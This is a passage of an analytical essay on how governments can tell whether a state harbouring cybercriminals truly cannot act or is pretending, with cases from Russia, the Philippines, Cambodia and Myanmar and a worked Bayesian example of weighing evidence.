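Other leaked messages suggest that parts of the Russian state took different views of ransomware. Some Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic to it, but that the ordinary police sided with the Americans. One member, "Professor", mentioned "paying" contacts in the foreign intelligence service, which could mean that they paid him for information or that he paid them to stay out of jail. Recorded Future also reports a researcher's claim that Vladimir Plotnikov, a member of parliament, took private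 flights to Dubai with Conti members. Even if he did take them, the flights wouldn't show that he could stop a prosecution.

Criminals can also be wrong about whom they are dealing with. In February 2026, Antoniuk reported in *Moscow man accused of posing as FSB officer* that Ruslan Satuchin was in custody for allegedly posing as an FSB officer and demanding money from Conti members to spare them prosecution. He denies it. If the accusation is true, at least one supposed FSB contact of Conti members was a fraud. But the scheme could only work on people who believed an FSB officer might sell them protection.

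The British agency says Kovalev had a relationship with Russia's intelligence services. The EU alleged no such tie when it sanctioned him in July 2026 for his part in Trickbot and Conti, perhaps because it didn't need one to justify the sanctions. It did publish his date of birth and the address of a flat in St Petersburg. Russia may dispute that he is Stern, but it can't claim to have no information about where to start looking for him.

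### Keyboards and elections

Much malware written by Russian speakers checks a computer's language settings before doing any damage. One strain shut itself down if it found any of 17 keyboard layouts, including Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Armenian.

The programmers evidently expected trouble if they hit computers at home. That is indirect evidence that the authorities there can act, since the programmers risked prison if they misjudged this. It isn't evidence of an agreement with the state, because thieves in many countries prefer victims whose police can't reach them. The list also included Ukrainian and Georgian, which would be unlikely choices for a list of the Kremlin's friends. The programmers more likely wanted to avoid the police throughout the former Soviet Union, although that doesn't explain the Arabic layout for Syria, a Russian ally. Recorded Future reports that gangs now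 also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The rule can't be very strict, since by the firm's count India was the seventh most attacked country in 2024.

Nershi and Grossman looked for political influence in the timing of ransomware attacks. They identified 4,194 victims from the websites where 55 ransomware groups published stolen data between May 2019 and May 2022. They classed eight groups as based in Russia and compared their attacks with those of the other groups on the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. If groups attack before elections only because victims pay faster then, groups based elsewhere should do the same.

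In the month before an election, Russia-based groups carried out an estimated 0.27 more attacks per day in the country holding it than they otherwise would have. The figure was 0.41 for the two months before and 0.42 for the three months before. The paper's text describes these as percentage increases in the chance of an attack, but they are numbers of attacks. The other groups showed no statistically significant rise.

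That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the other groups' estimates also rose, by 0.21, 0.22 and 0.17 attacks per day, with more uncertainty. If one treats the two sets of estimates as independent, chance could explain the gap between them in all three periods. A second analysis, which asked only whether there was at least one attack on a given day, supports the authors better:

| Period before the election | Rise in the chance of an attack by a Russia-based group | Rise for other groups |
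|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.9 percentage points | 4.5 points |
| Two months | 10.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Three months | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |

Here chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap over three months, and a borderline one over two.

But the result rests on five elections. Canada's and Germany's were six days apart, and Italy's was a presidential vote by members of parliament and regional delegates, not the public. Statistical tests on six countries also tend to understate the uncertainty. However, the comparison group includes gangs of unknown origin, and if any of them are Russian, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one.

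Nershi and Grossman doubt that the Kremlin ordered the extra attacks. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly, and those on media, finance, energy and utilities fell. Most of the rise was among other victims. They tentatively suggest that hackers hired by the state before an election reuse the same break-in methods to make money for themselves. A later version of the work, summarised in Stanford's *New Paper*, found the rise only in the last two months, and found that companies which had left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion were more likely to be attacked. These findings concern what Russia might gain from the gangs and provide almost no evidence about whether its police could arrest them.

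### The major with a hundred gold bars

In April 2024 a Russian court sentenced Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, a former FSB major, to nine years in prison for taking a $1.7 million bribe from hackers. He had run a counterintelligence department in Perm and specialised in fighting cybercrime, according to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*. He discovered the hackers in 2016 and offered them protection for money. The hackers wanted a "roof", the Russian criminal term for a corrupt official who ignores their hacking and obstructs other authorities if the hackers are arrested (Krebs on Security, 2024).

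In February 2022, the Interior Ministry's computer-crime department arrested six people for selling stolen payment cards. They had paid Tsaregorodtsev for protection, and they told investigators about him. He had acquired expensive cars, property and 100 gold bars. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had failed to provide the protection he sold.

In *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024), a paper from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, Justin Sherman argues that the FSB may have let Tsaregorodtsev be convicted to preserve hackers' trust in the protection its officers sell. Defending a man who took money and delivered nothing would have damaged that trust. Tsaregorodtsev was also expendable, as a provincial officer with no apparent political task and no powerful relatives. Sherman rejects the view that the case was a crackdown,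 although police arrested hackers whose stolen cards came from Americans, followed the evidence into a more powerful agency, and got a long sentence for one of its officers. He contrasts the case with that of Lurk, a gang of which Russia imprisoned 21 members in 2022. One of them had published material claiming that the FSB recruited them to hack the US Democratic Party, but the authorities announced no investigation of any FSB officer.

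Sherman admits that it is very hard to know what happened in Perm, and nothing public shows what the FSB's leaders were thinking. The bribery investigation and conviction need no special explanation. But the case shows that an officer responsible for catching hackers knew who these hackers were for about six years and let them keep operating. During that time, Russia's failure to arrest them was not due to a lack of skill or American evidence.

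### Corruption, rivalry and war as explanations

The same facts can also suggest a less calculating Russia. Officers take bribes for their own benefit, agencies compete, and what looks from abroad like a policy of sparing useful criminals may be the sum of many private deals. In Perm, the Interior Ministry exposed an FSB officer. In Moscow, an Investigative Committee major named Tambiev extorted members of a cybercrime ring over a fortune of 14 billion roubles ($147 million). They reported him to the FSB, and he was arrested in 2022, according to an article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories. The hackers also went to prison.

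War and a shortage of skilled investigators could also explain much of this pattern. The FSB has had other priorities since February 2022, and programmers can earn more outside the police. A force with few specialists would sensibly start with crimes against Russians, whose complaints it receives and whose computers it can examine. The result would look much the same as deliberate selection. Neither Recorded Future nor Sherman gives staffing figures that would help test this explanation.

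Shortages are a poor explanation for Russia's failure to act against the best-known suspects, though. It takes specialists to work out who is behind an online name, but foreign governments have already published who they think these suspects are. Ukraine, which is fighting the same war with fewer resources, worked with German police to expose two suspected members of a ransomware group in its western regions and to identify the Russian they believe led it, as dev.ua's *Members of a hacker group linked to the Russian Federation were exposed* reports. Ukraine had foreign help and a strong motive to please its allies, but the case shows that a country at war can do this work when it has both.

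The cases can be set side by side:

| Suspects | Harm to Russian interests | Foreign action beforehand | Known Russian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank thieves, 2016 | Yes | None reported | Fifty arrests |
| Card sellers in Perm, 2022 | Perhaps: Russians used the shops to hide purchases from regulators | The United States had contacted Russian police | Six arrests |
| Cryptex, 2024 | Unclear | Seizures and sanctions | Nearly 100 detained |
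| Aeza, 2025 | Yes, through the drug trade | None reported | Two heads arrested |
| Meduza Stealer, 2025 | Yes | None reported | Three arrests |
| LeakBase, 2026 | None evident | Seizure of its domains | One arrest |
| Four wanted Trickbot members | None evident | Public naming, most-wanted list | None seen by autumn 2025 |
| Evil Corp's leaders | None evident | Indictments, sanctions, rewards | None known |

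Foreign pressure alone can't explain who gets arrested, because Evil Corp and Trickbot have faced more of it than anyone. Their reported ties to the security services set them apart, which favours Recorded Future's theory. However, the comparison is biased because more is known about these two gangs. Foreign agencies spent years investigating them, and somebody leaked Conti's chats. Nobody has leaked the chats of Cryptex, whose owner may also have had friends in the FSB but received less help from them.

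Russia could arrest Yakubets or Turashev if its leaders made it a priority, whether the obstacle is a policy or a well-connected father-in-law. A state that can send an FSB major to prison for nine years can overrule the father-in-law, a retired officer. Under the counterfactual definition, Russia is therefore unwilling in these cases, but it is quite possible that it cannot catch hackers whom nobody has identified.

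The explanations differ over who would have to change their mind. Sherman describes the FSB's dealings with cybercriminals as "certainly not top-down". The EU's statement of July 2026 accuses the FSB's 16th Center of "controlling a variety of cyber threat groups", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex* (2026), but this doesn't prove that the FSB controls extortion gangs. Koroleva's example of such a group, in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (2026), is Turla, which hacks for the state, spying on governments, and doesn't live off ransoms.

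No public document shows Putin or his senior officials ordering anyone to leave a ransomware gang alone. They must know about the accusations, since American presidents have raised them and foreign governments have published suspects' names, so they at least tolerate the gangs. The insider who told Stern to lie low could have been carrying out a Kremlin decision, or selling a favour that his superiors knew nothing about.

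## Cybercrime in the Philippines, Cambodia and Myanmar: three different reasons for inaction

Russia is a poor example of a government that really can't act, because its police can catch hackers. The Philippines really couldn't act in 2000, when it had a suspect and some evidence but no law against what he had done. Cambodia's government says the people behind the country's huge online fraud industry are out of its reach, which is at best partly true. Myanmar's military rulers don't control the areas where similar fraud gangs work, but some of the militias that do have been their allies.

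### The Philippines and the ILOVEYOU virus

On 4 May 2000, people in Asia, then Europe and the United States, began receiving an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Opening the attachment destroyed files and sent the same email to everyone in the victim's address book. Estimates of the damage reached $10 billion. Internet companies traced the virus to a telephone line in the Manila flat of Onel de Guzman, a computer student. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, his college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that stole internet passwords, which the virus also did.

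Detectives from the National Bureau of Investigation were watching the flat within two days. Pinsent Masons' *Love Bug arrest* explains that they could not go in at once because hacking was not a crime. When they raided the flat on 8 May, they found 17 diskettes and some telephones, but no computer or modem. A bureau official admitted that the lack of a law might have given someone time to destroy evidence.

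The bureau then spent more than a month looking for a law that applied. It settled on charges of theft and of violating a 1998 act against the misuse of credit cards, account numbers and passwords. A senior justice department official had already decided in May that the act did not cover computer crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. In August prosecutors dismissed the charge under the act for the same reason, and the theft charge for lack of evidence.

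By then hacking was a crime, because President Joseph Estrada had signed the Electronic Commerce Act on 14 June, six weeks after the outbreak. The act, *Republic Act No. 8792*, punishes hacking and spreading viruses with six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos. But prosecutors could not apply it to what de Guzman had done in May.

The Philippines could not have extradited him either. Its treaty with the United States covers only conduct that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines* (1996). The treaty also forbids either country to refuse a request because the suspect is its citizen, so the Philippines had already given up the excuse that Russia uses.

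The new law is evidence of good faith, because a government that wanted to shelter hackers would have had strong reasons not to pass it. Its three-year maximum sentence is above the treaty's threshold for extradition, so the next virus writer could be tried in Manila or extradited to the United States. The detectives also seem to have acted in good faith. In September 2000 they asked the justice department to revive the charges, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*. *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) reports that they were still pursuing de Guzman in court a year after the outbreak.

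The Philippines closed this legal gap less quickly than it seems, though. Cutler (2000) reported in *Philippines / Cyber Law* that the bill had been before Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. The virus only led them to pass it sooner. The Philippines could not prosecute in May 2000, but its politicians could have closed the gap in the previous four years and had not cared enough to do so. This was neglect, and there is no sign that anyone in Manila was gaining from it.

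Passing a law also takes little effort, so it matters whether the state enforced it. Sosa, in *Country Report on Cybercrime*, dates the first conviction for hacking to September 2005. The defendant pleaded guilty and got probation. He had attacked the Philippine government's own website, so the case is weak evidence that the police would work as hard for foreign victims. Sosa, who was a senior Philippine police officer, blames a lack of resources for much of the slow progress. Most officers had no proper training in digital evidence, the budget was tiny, and the country's first emergency response team depended on volunteers. The 2000 act did not cover online fraud, and a broader law came only in 2012.

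Twenty years after the outbreak, de Guzman admitted to the BBC that he had created the virus, according to NoypiGeeks, a Philippine technology site. By then he was repairing telephones in Manila. The detectives had suspected the right man, and nobody seems to have been protecting him.

### Cambodia's scam compounds

A scam compound is a guarded group of buildings where workers cheat people online, often by winning their trust and selling them fake investments. Many of the workers were lured by false job offers and are held by force. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 100,000 people in Cambodia and 120,000 in Myanmar might be working under such conditions. The UN later estimated, according to DW, that people worldwide lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to online scammers in 2025. Many of the scammers are in Southeast Asia.

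Cambodia's government has described two limits on what it can do. Chhay Sinarith, who leads its campaign against the scams, said organisers were working far beyond the reach of local police, according to The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026). The other limit was that Cambodia had broad rules on cybercrime but no comprehensive law on scams in February 2026, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Cambodia floats new law in crackdown on gangs running scam farms* (2026).

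The first claim is partly true, since much of the money and many of the bosses are foreign, but the compounds are large, guarded sites inside Cambodia. The legal excuse is much weaker than the Philippine one because human trafficking and unlawful imprisonment were already crimes in Cambodia. The police could free captives and arrest guards without a law on scams. When the government did want such a law, it had one in force by April, according to *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* (Chheang, 2026).

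Outsiders had long suspected that officials were protecting the industry. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited reports of collusion between officials and the gangs. The US State Department has put Cambodia in the lowest category of its annual trafficking report since 2022, and has described official complicity there as widespread. Loughlin (2025) writes that the compounds stood on land owned by politically connected businessmen and that the authorities quietly dropped investigations, if they ever opened them. Foreign operators received citizenship and honours.

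The most detailed evidence is in Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026), which draws on interviews with 151 survivors. Amnesty identified 86 compounds, visited 82 of them, and found that all had security guards. By comparing uniforms, identification numbers and videos that guards had posted on TikTok, it linked more than 20 soldiers and police officers to the security companies and to at least 22 compounds. At three compounds, people who appeared to be serving soldiers were training, leading or supervising the guards. Amnesty says that an army colonel controls the largest of the companies, which it linked to at least 15 compounds, but he says he only advised the owner.

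The findings undermine the idea that the industry was beyond the state's reach, because twenty-odd of its own soldiers and policemen were working at the compounds. But they could have been earning extra money without their superiors' knowledge, so the findings don't prove that the government directed anything.

### The Prince Group and the crackdown

Chen Zhi, who was born in China and became a Cambodian citizen, founded the Prince Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates. He advised both Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen. In October 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Chen, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on his group, as Wong reported in *Cambodia's Prince Group Sanctioned By US and UK Over Global Fraud* (2025). The prosecutors accused him of running forced-labour compounds and using bribes and political influence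 to keep the police away, and moved to seize bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The group denied wrongdoing, and Hun Manet said he had known nothing of its activities.

A royal decree stripped Chen of his Cambodian nationality in December. On 7 January 2026 Chinese police escorted him from Phnom Penh to China, and two associates followed in April and June, according to the Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (2026). In July, China added a charge of intentional injury, which could carry the death penalty, as Zhang reported in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (2026).

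Meanwhile the government was raiding compounds. Hun Manet had ordered a crackdown in July 2025, and AP's *Cambodia aims to shut down all online scam centers within weeks* (2026) reported in March that officials had targeted 250 sites and shut about 200. But in June Amnesty said the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86 compounds Amnesty knew of, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reported that Amnesty's count of compounds had risen from 53 a year earlier, though some of the increase may reflect a longer search.

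By September a Cambodian official was claiming that the authorities had dismantled all 86 large compounds, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia showcases dismantled cyber scam compounds to press ahead of int'l conference* (2026). That matches Amnesty's number, but outsiders can't tell whether the sites are the same because the government has not provided a full list of those it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). The official deportation figures are also hard to reconcile. The government reported about 30,000 deportations by March but 22,000 by August, perhaps because the later figure covers only people directly involved in scams.

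Still, Amnesty itself wrote in October that the big compounds appeared to be dormant. The authorities had also frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts, according to The Star's *Cambodia freezes RM1.2bil linked to online scams* (2026).

### What the sudden action shows about the earlier inaction

Like Saudi Arabia's campaign against al-Qaeda after 2003, Cambodia's crackdown suggests that the state could have acted earlier. But in both cases the state's means had changed along with its motives. Cambodia had a new law, a joint investigation with China and closer contact with the FBI. It was also not responsible for every closure, since Thai soldiers were inspecting a compound inside Cambodia in April 2026, after fighting on the border. Foreign help and new powers matter much more for tracing cryptocurrency or finding a boss in another country than for closing a guarded compound whose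 address is known or detaining a man who advised the prime minister. Chen's nationality might have been a legal obstacle to sending him abroad, but the state revoked it by decree within two months of the American indictment.

The main change was that inaction had become more harmful to Cambodia. The crackdown began three months before the sanctions on the Prince Group, but the sanctions may well have sped it up. China was also pressing Cambodia to act, because many of the victims were Chinese. Hun Manet said that the scams were hurting tourism and investment and had given the country a bad name. In DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026), Jacob Sims, a Harvard researcher, says that ending the industry will require above all "a willingness to hold elite perpetrators to account".

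A kinder reading is that Hun Manet, who took office only in 2023, wanted to act earlier but could not take on tycoons close to his father until foreign pressure strengthened his position. That would make him like a president whose security service protects criminals, and one would expect him to use his stronger position against the protectors. The authorities say they have disciplined 77 police officers, which partly supports this reading. But Amnesty knew of no investigation into the five security companies, their owners or their wider connections to the state.

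Sending Chen to China kept him out of an American court, where he might have talked about Cambodian officials. This is weak evidence of a cover-up, because Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States.

Cambodia was therefore mostly unwilling to act against the large compounds, and it had less excuse than the Philippines. Its claim of limited means is more believable now than when it first made it. Officials say the gangs have moved into rented houses, hotel rooms and vehicles, and a police force that can close a compound of a thousand people may try and still fail to find six gang members in a flat.

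### Myanmar's border compounds

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and has since lost much of the country in a civil war. The best-known scam compounds grew up along the Chinese and Thai borders, in areas controlled by militias. Early in 2025 the military government's state media complained that the compounds' electricity and internet came from neighbouring countries. That was largely true on the Thai border, but the complaint left out the army's dealings with the militias.

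In 2009 Myanmar's army drove a rebel force out of Kokang, on the Chinese border, and left the area to allied local families. Scam compounds later flourished under them. During 2023 China pressed Myanmar to act against the compounds, with disappointing results. That October three rebel armies attacked, promising among other things to wipe out the scams. Many observers think China had stopped restraining the rebels.

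Results then came quickly. In November Chinese police issued warrants for four members of the Ming family, one of the most powerful in Kokang. Within days Myanmar's authorities handed over three of them and reported that the fourth had killed himself. Later that month China said it had received 31,000 suspects from northern Myanmar. After the rebels took Kokang's main town in January 2024, the military government handed over ten more suspects, including the head of another leading family.

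Myanmar's army could not hold Kokang, as its defeat proved. But it could hand over named men once China insisted and the men were no longer much use as allies. Its failure to act against them earlier was therefore at least partly a choice.

The army was more dependent on its allies near Myawaddy, a trading town across a river from Thailand. The main militia there began in 2010 as a border guard force under the army's command. Its leader, Saw Chit Thu, distanced it from the army in 2024 and renamed it the Karen National Army, but that April it helped the army return to Myawaddy after rebels took the town. The US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, accusing it of leasing land to scam gangs, selling them electricity and guarding their compounds.

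The army probably could not have evicted the gangs by force, because it would have had to fight this militia in the middle of a war it was already losing in many places. The militia could have evicted them, since it controlled the roads and, if the Treasury is right, supplied the guards, but it left the gangs alone because they paid it.

Thailand tested this in February 2025 by cutting electricity, internet connections and fuel to five areas across the border. Scammers had recently abducted a Chinese actor by way of Thailand, which frightened off Chinese tourists, and a senior Chinese police official had come to the border to demand action. Within weeks, the Karen militias had removed about 7,000 people from the compounds.

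The power cuts did not shut the compounds down, because the gangs had generators and satellite internet. Thailand had cut the supply to some compounds in 2023 without lasting effect. But in 2025 the militias came under pressure from Thailand and China at once, and they needed no new equipment or training to let people go. Since the Thai cuts and the Chinese visits came close together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

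The gains were also incomplete, as satellite images showed new buildings going up by the autumn. In October 2025 the army raided KK Park, one of the most notorious compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 of its Starlink satellite internet terminals near suspected scam centres. The army was able to enter KK Park, presumably with the militia's consent, which suggests that the lack of that consent had been the main obstacle.

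An outside government would therefore have wasted its time by demanding that the army clear the whole border. It could reasonably have asked the army to hand over particular men within the army's reach, and it could have pressed the militia leaders and their suppliers. Thailand, which had been one of those suppliers for years, could have done more than it had.

### Locating offenders does not show who consents

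The first way to find out where cybercriminals are is to ask people who investigate them. Miranda Bruce, Jonathan Lusthaus and colleagues surveyed experts for the World Cybercrime Index because offenders hide their locations, which makes technical data alone a poor guide (*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, 2024). Between March and October 2021, 92 experts named the countries they thought were the main sources of each of five types of cybercrime committed for money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia and Ukraine Top Inaugural World Cybercrime Index*.

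The University of Oxford's *Mapping Global Cybercriminals* (2024) ranks Russia first by a wide margin as a source of cybercrime, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania, with Britain eighth. Neither Cambodia nor Myanmar made the top ten. Respondents answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *Most cybercriminal threats are concentrated in just a few countries* (2024), the researchers would like a larger and more globally representative panel, and acknowledge that the line between crime for profit and state-protected activity is sometimes blurred.

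The CyberPeace Institute (2025), an organisation in Geneva, took the other approach and collected published evidence about 290 ransomware groups. It could not place 122 of them. It connected the other 168 to 40 countries, most often Russia, and graded its confidence in each connection:

| Confidence | Groups placed | Connected to Russia | Russia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 11 | 50% |
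| Medium | 41 | 27 | 66% |
| Low | 105 | 74 | 70% |
| All | 168 | 112 | 67% |

Russia's share rises as the evidence gets weaker. A low-confidence attribution can rest on the language of a ransom note or on a group's habit of sparing former Soviet countries. The institute also counts low-confidence groups as Russian when it can trace them only to the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. Russia would still lead if only the strongest evidence counted, but by less. The index and the dataset agree about Russia, but they aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on the judgement of professional investigators.

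Neither source records what a government did when told about the offenders, so their presence alone can't show that it consented. Ukraine came second in the index, yet in 2021 its police helped search 21 places in and around Kyiv, leading to the arrest of six suspected members of the Cl0p ransomware gang. The United States came fourth, and few people would take that as proof that Washington shelters hackers. Offenders may operate from a country because it has skilled programmers or good connections, or because they grew up there. According to the University of Oxford's *World-first Cybercrime Index maps the global geography of cybercrime*, Federico Varese, one of the index's creators, hopes to test whether cybercrime goes with national characteristics such as education, income and corruption.

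The location of servers is an even worse guide to a state's consent. When the CyberPeace Institute examined the technical equipment of 24 ransomware groups, it found addresses in 60 countries. More groups used addresses in the United States, Germany and Russia than in any other country. The three most popular hosting providers were all headquartered in the United States.

The dataset can even make a cooperative state look worse. Court judgments and police operations can give a connection the highest grade, so a government that arrests a gang provides firm evidence that the gang was on its territory. If it protects the gang instead, it provides no such evidence, and the gang may be among the 122 that the institute could not place.

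## How much each kind of evidence proves

A gang's presence in a country is weak evidence about the government, because gangs also live under cooperative governments. Evidence helps an outside government tell whether a host state is pretending or truly cannot act only if that evidence is more likely to turn up in one case than in the other.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence proves. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. When H's foreign minister expresses regret about the hospitals, the ratio is close to one, because honest governments and pretenders are about equally likely to express regret. The outside government therefore learns almost nothing from the statement.

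Likelihood ratios are easiest to use with odds. If the odds are 4 to 1 that H is pretending, the probability is 4/5, or 80%. By Bayes' theorem, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an outside government thinks H is as likely to be pretending as telling the truth. It asks H for the telephone number of the data centre's night manager, which would be easy to give, and H refuses. H later lets foreign inspectors into the building. The percentages below are invented.

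| Evidence | Chance if H is pretending | Chance if H truly cannot act | Odds that H is pretending | Probability that H is pretending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| H refuses the cheap request | 60% | 15% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| H accepts inspectors | 10% | 50% | 4 to 5 | 44% |

Pretenders refuse the request four times as often as honest states, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a state is pretending by four. Honest states accept inspectors five times as often as pretenders, so accepting them divides those odds by five. If H had given the telephone number at the start, the odds would have been multiplied by 40/85, and the probability that it was pretending would have fallen from 50% to 32%. A good answer to an easy request counts for less than a refusal because many pretenders would give it too.

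Now suppose H had also refused a second easy request, for the data centre's connection records. If the two refusals were independent, multiplying by four again would give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability that H is pretending. But if both came from one order by the foreign minister not to answer any foreign letter that week, the second refusal was certain to follow the first whether H was pretending or not, so its ratio is one and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Often the two refusals are only partly connected. If a pretender that has refused once refuses again 90% of the time, and an honest state 60% of the time, the second refusal has a ratio of 1.5 and the probability rises to 86%.

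Counting the same order twice could change the decision. After H accepts inspectors, the correct probability that it is pretending is 44%, but double counting gives 76%. A government that had decided to press H only if this probability was above 75% would then press a state that was probably telling the truth.

Nobody has measured these ratios for real states, so a government has to guess them and should try both high and low values. If the refusal's ratio is between 2 and 8, and accepting inspectors divides the odds by 3 to 10, the final probability is between 17% and 73%. With a range that wide, the government needs better evidence before it chooses between help and pressure.

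### What the state is able to do

Capacity indices score whole countries on how well their governments function. Deeks points to an annual index of failed states as one public source for judging whether a government controls part of its territory. Such a score is a reasonable basis for the starting odds that a state truly cannot act, but it is an average, and a government that has lost control of its mountains may still be able to telephone a data centre in its capital. A state that is pretending could withhold statistics to look weak, but it seldom needs to, because a middling score fits pretenders and honest states equally well.

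A strong country can also lack the one thing a task requires. In August 2000 Russia had nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest navies. When its submarine *Kursk* sank with 118 men on board, it came to rest about 107 metres down, and no Russian deep-sea diver was trained to go below 100 metres, according to an EBSCO reference article.

Demonstrated capacity, meaning what a state has already done in a comparable case, is better evidence than an index because it concerns the task itself. Russian police showed that they could find hackers when they caught fifty people suspected of robbing banks by computer. A state that is pretending can't easily erase public arrests, so it will probably argue that the new case is different, and sometimes it is. An outside government should find out who did the earlier work, how long it took, how much foreign help they had and whether they still have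 their jobs. The Independent reported that the Russian navy had once employed deep-sea divers but discharged them for lack of money, so anyone relying on its past record would have overestimated it.

How quickly a government protects its own interests is evidence of both its ability and its willingness to act. Suppose someone uses H's data centre to publish the president's bank statements, and the police disconnect the machines in forty minutes. H can hardly claim a month later that disconnecting machines in the same building takes three days. This evidence is hard for a pretender to fake, because it would have to leave its own leaders exposed to look slow. The comparison is fair only if both response times are measured from when the police have a usable lead, since a local victim can bring his computer to the police station while a foreign complaint has to be translated. Slowness doesn't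 prove indifference, either. Even with his own sailors trapped in the *Kursk*, the fleet's commander at first did nothing, perhaps because he feared giving his superiors bad news, according to EBSCO.

### Whom the police arrest, and who gets a warning

If the police arrest hackers who rob local banks but not those who rob foreign ones, general weakness can't be the whole explanation. Weakness can still be part of it, because a short-staffed force may put local victims first. An outside government can test this by giving the police complete files on ten hackers with foreign victims, including addresses and translated evidence, so that these cases take no more effort than local ones. If the police still arrest none of them, a shortage of staff explains little. A state that is pretending might arrest two low-ranking hackers on light charges, so outsiders should record each suspect's rank and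 the charge as well as the number of arrests.

A tip-off to suspects has a much higher likelihood ratio, because a government that merely lacks means has no reason to warn anyone, and whoever gives the warning must know about the raid and how to reach the suspects. But one corrupt clerk can warn them against the wishes of every minister, so a tip-off is stronger evidence that somebody is protecting the suspects than that the government is. An empty flat doesn't by itself show that there was a tip-off, since pretenders usually blame bad luck and honest police sometimes miss suspects by chance.

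Giving different information to different offices can help investigators tell a leak from bad luck. Suppose they know of ten flats that a gang uses. They give five addresses to the police and the other five to the prosecutor, and ask both to wait a week. If each flat has a one in ten chance of emptying in an ordinary week, all five on the police list would empty by coincidence only once in 100,000 weeks. That figure assumes that the tenants move independently, but a single scare could send the whole gang away. If the police list empties while the prosecutor's five flats stay occupied, a leak from the police is a much better explanation than a general scare. The drawback of this test is that five suspects may escape.

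### Small requests that outsiders can check

An outside government learns more from making several small requests of H than from demanding that H solve the whole problem. The requests should vary in difficulty and in how much they would hurt anyone H might be protecting.

| | Would hurt nobody H might be protecting | Would hurt somebody H might be protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Name an official whom foreign engineers can telephone. Nearly every state can agree, so agreement proves little. | Hand over the data centre's customer list. A refusal is good evidence of pretence. |
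| Hard | Find every copy of the AI system on the national network. Failure suggests a lack of means. | Arrest an armed gang leader in a border region. Honest states and pretenders may both fail. |

A state that is truly too weak to act tends to stop cooperating when the work becomes difficult, while one that is pretending tends to stop when the work threatens someone it protects, even if the task would take ten minutes. Easy requests that would hurt someone the state protects are therefore the most useful for telling the two apart.

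A state that is pretending can grant every harmless request and present the total as proof of good faith, as Putin did with his twelve complete answers to American inquiries. It can also send a thick file that contains nothing useful. The outside government can guard against this by including a question whose answer it already knows, such as the date a certain customer rented a machine. A wrong answer could still be an honest mistake, and silence may mean only that the letter went to the wrong ministry. The outside government should therefore telephone a named official and ask again before it counts silence as a refusal.

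### Costly steps and action under pressure

Arresting a person whom the state has protected is better evidence of good faith than answering letters, because a state that is only pretending loses an ally and risks having him describe their dealings in court. The easiest way to fake this is to arrest someone who is no longer useful, charge him with something minor and release him quietly. Members of the ransomware gang REvil would have suited that purpose, because foreign police had already forced its servers offline. An honest government can fail to make an arrest if the suspect has more gunmen nearby than the police do, as Libya's government found with Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. Outsiders should check how useful the suspect still was when he was arrested, and whether he is still in custody a year later.

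Some governments act only when inaction starts to harm them. Pakistani officials used to say that Sajid Mir, who allegedly directed the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which killed 166 people, was dead. His death would have fully excused their failure to arrest him, and Western governments asked for proof. At the time, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance, was deciding whether to remove Pakistan from its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. According to Dawn's *Top LeT man Sajid Mir quietly held, jailed in terror financing case* (2022), Mir became a major sticking point late in 2021. EFSAS, a think tank, writes that Pakistan was still calling him dead that December and arrested him on 21 April 2022.

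The Diplomat's *Pakistani Court Sentences Militant Linked to 2008 Mumbai Attacks* (2022) reports that a Lahore court sentenced him early in June to fifteen and a half years for financing terrorism, in a case unrelated to Mumbai. The authorities kept his detention out of the news. But they showed his conviction to FATF, which found that month that Pakistan's cases now reached "senior leaders and commanders" of terrorist groups, according to The Friday Times' *Lashkar-e-Taiba Militant's Conviction and Sentencing Led FATF to Clear Pakistan* (2022).

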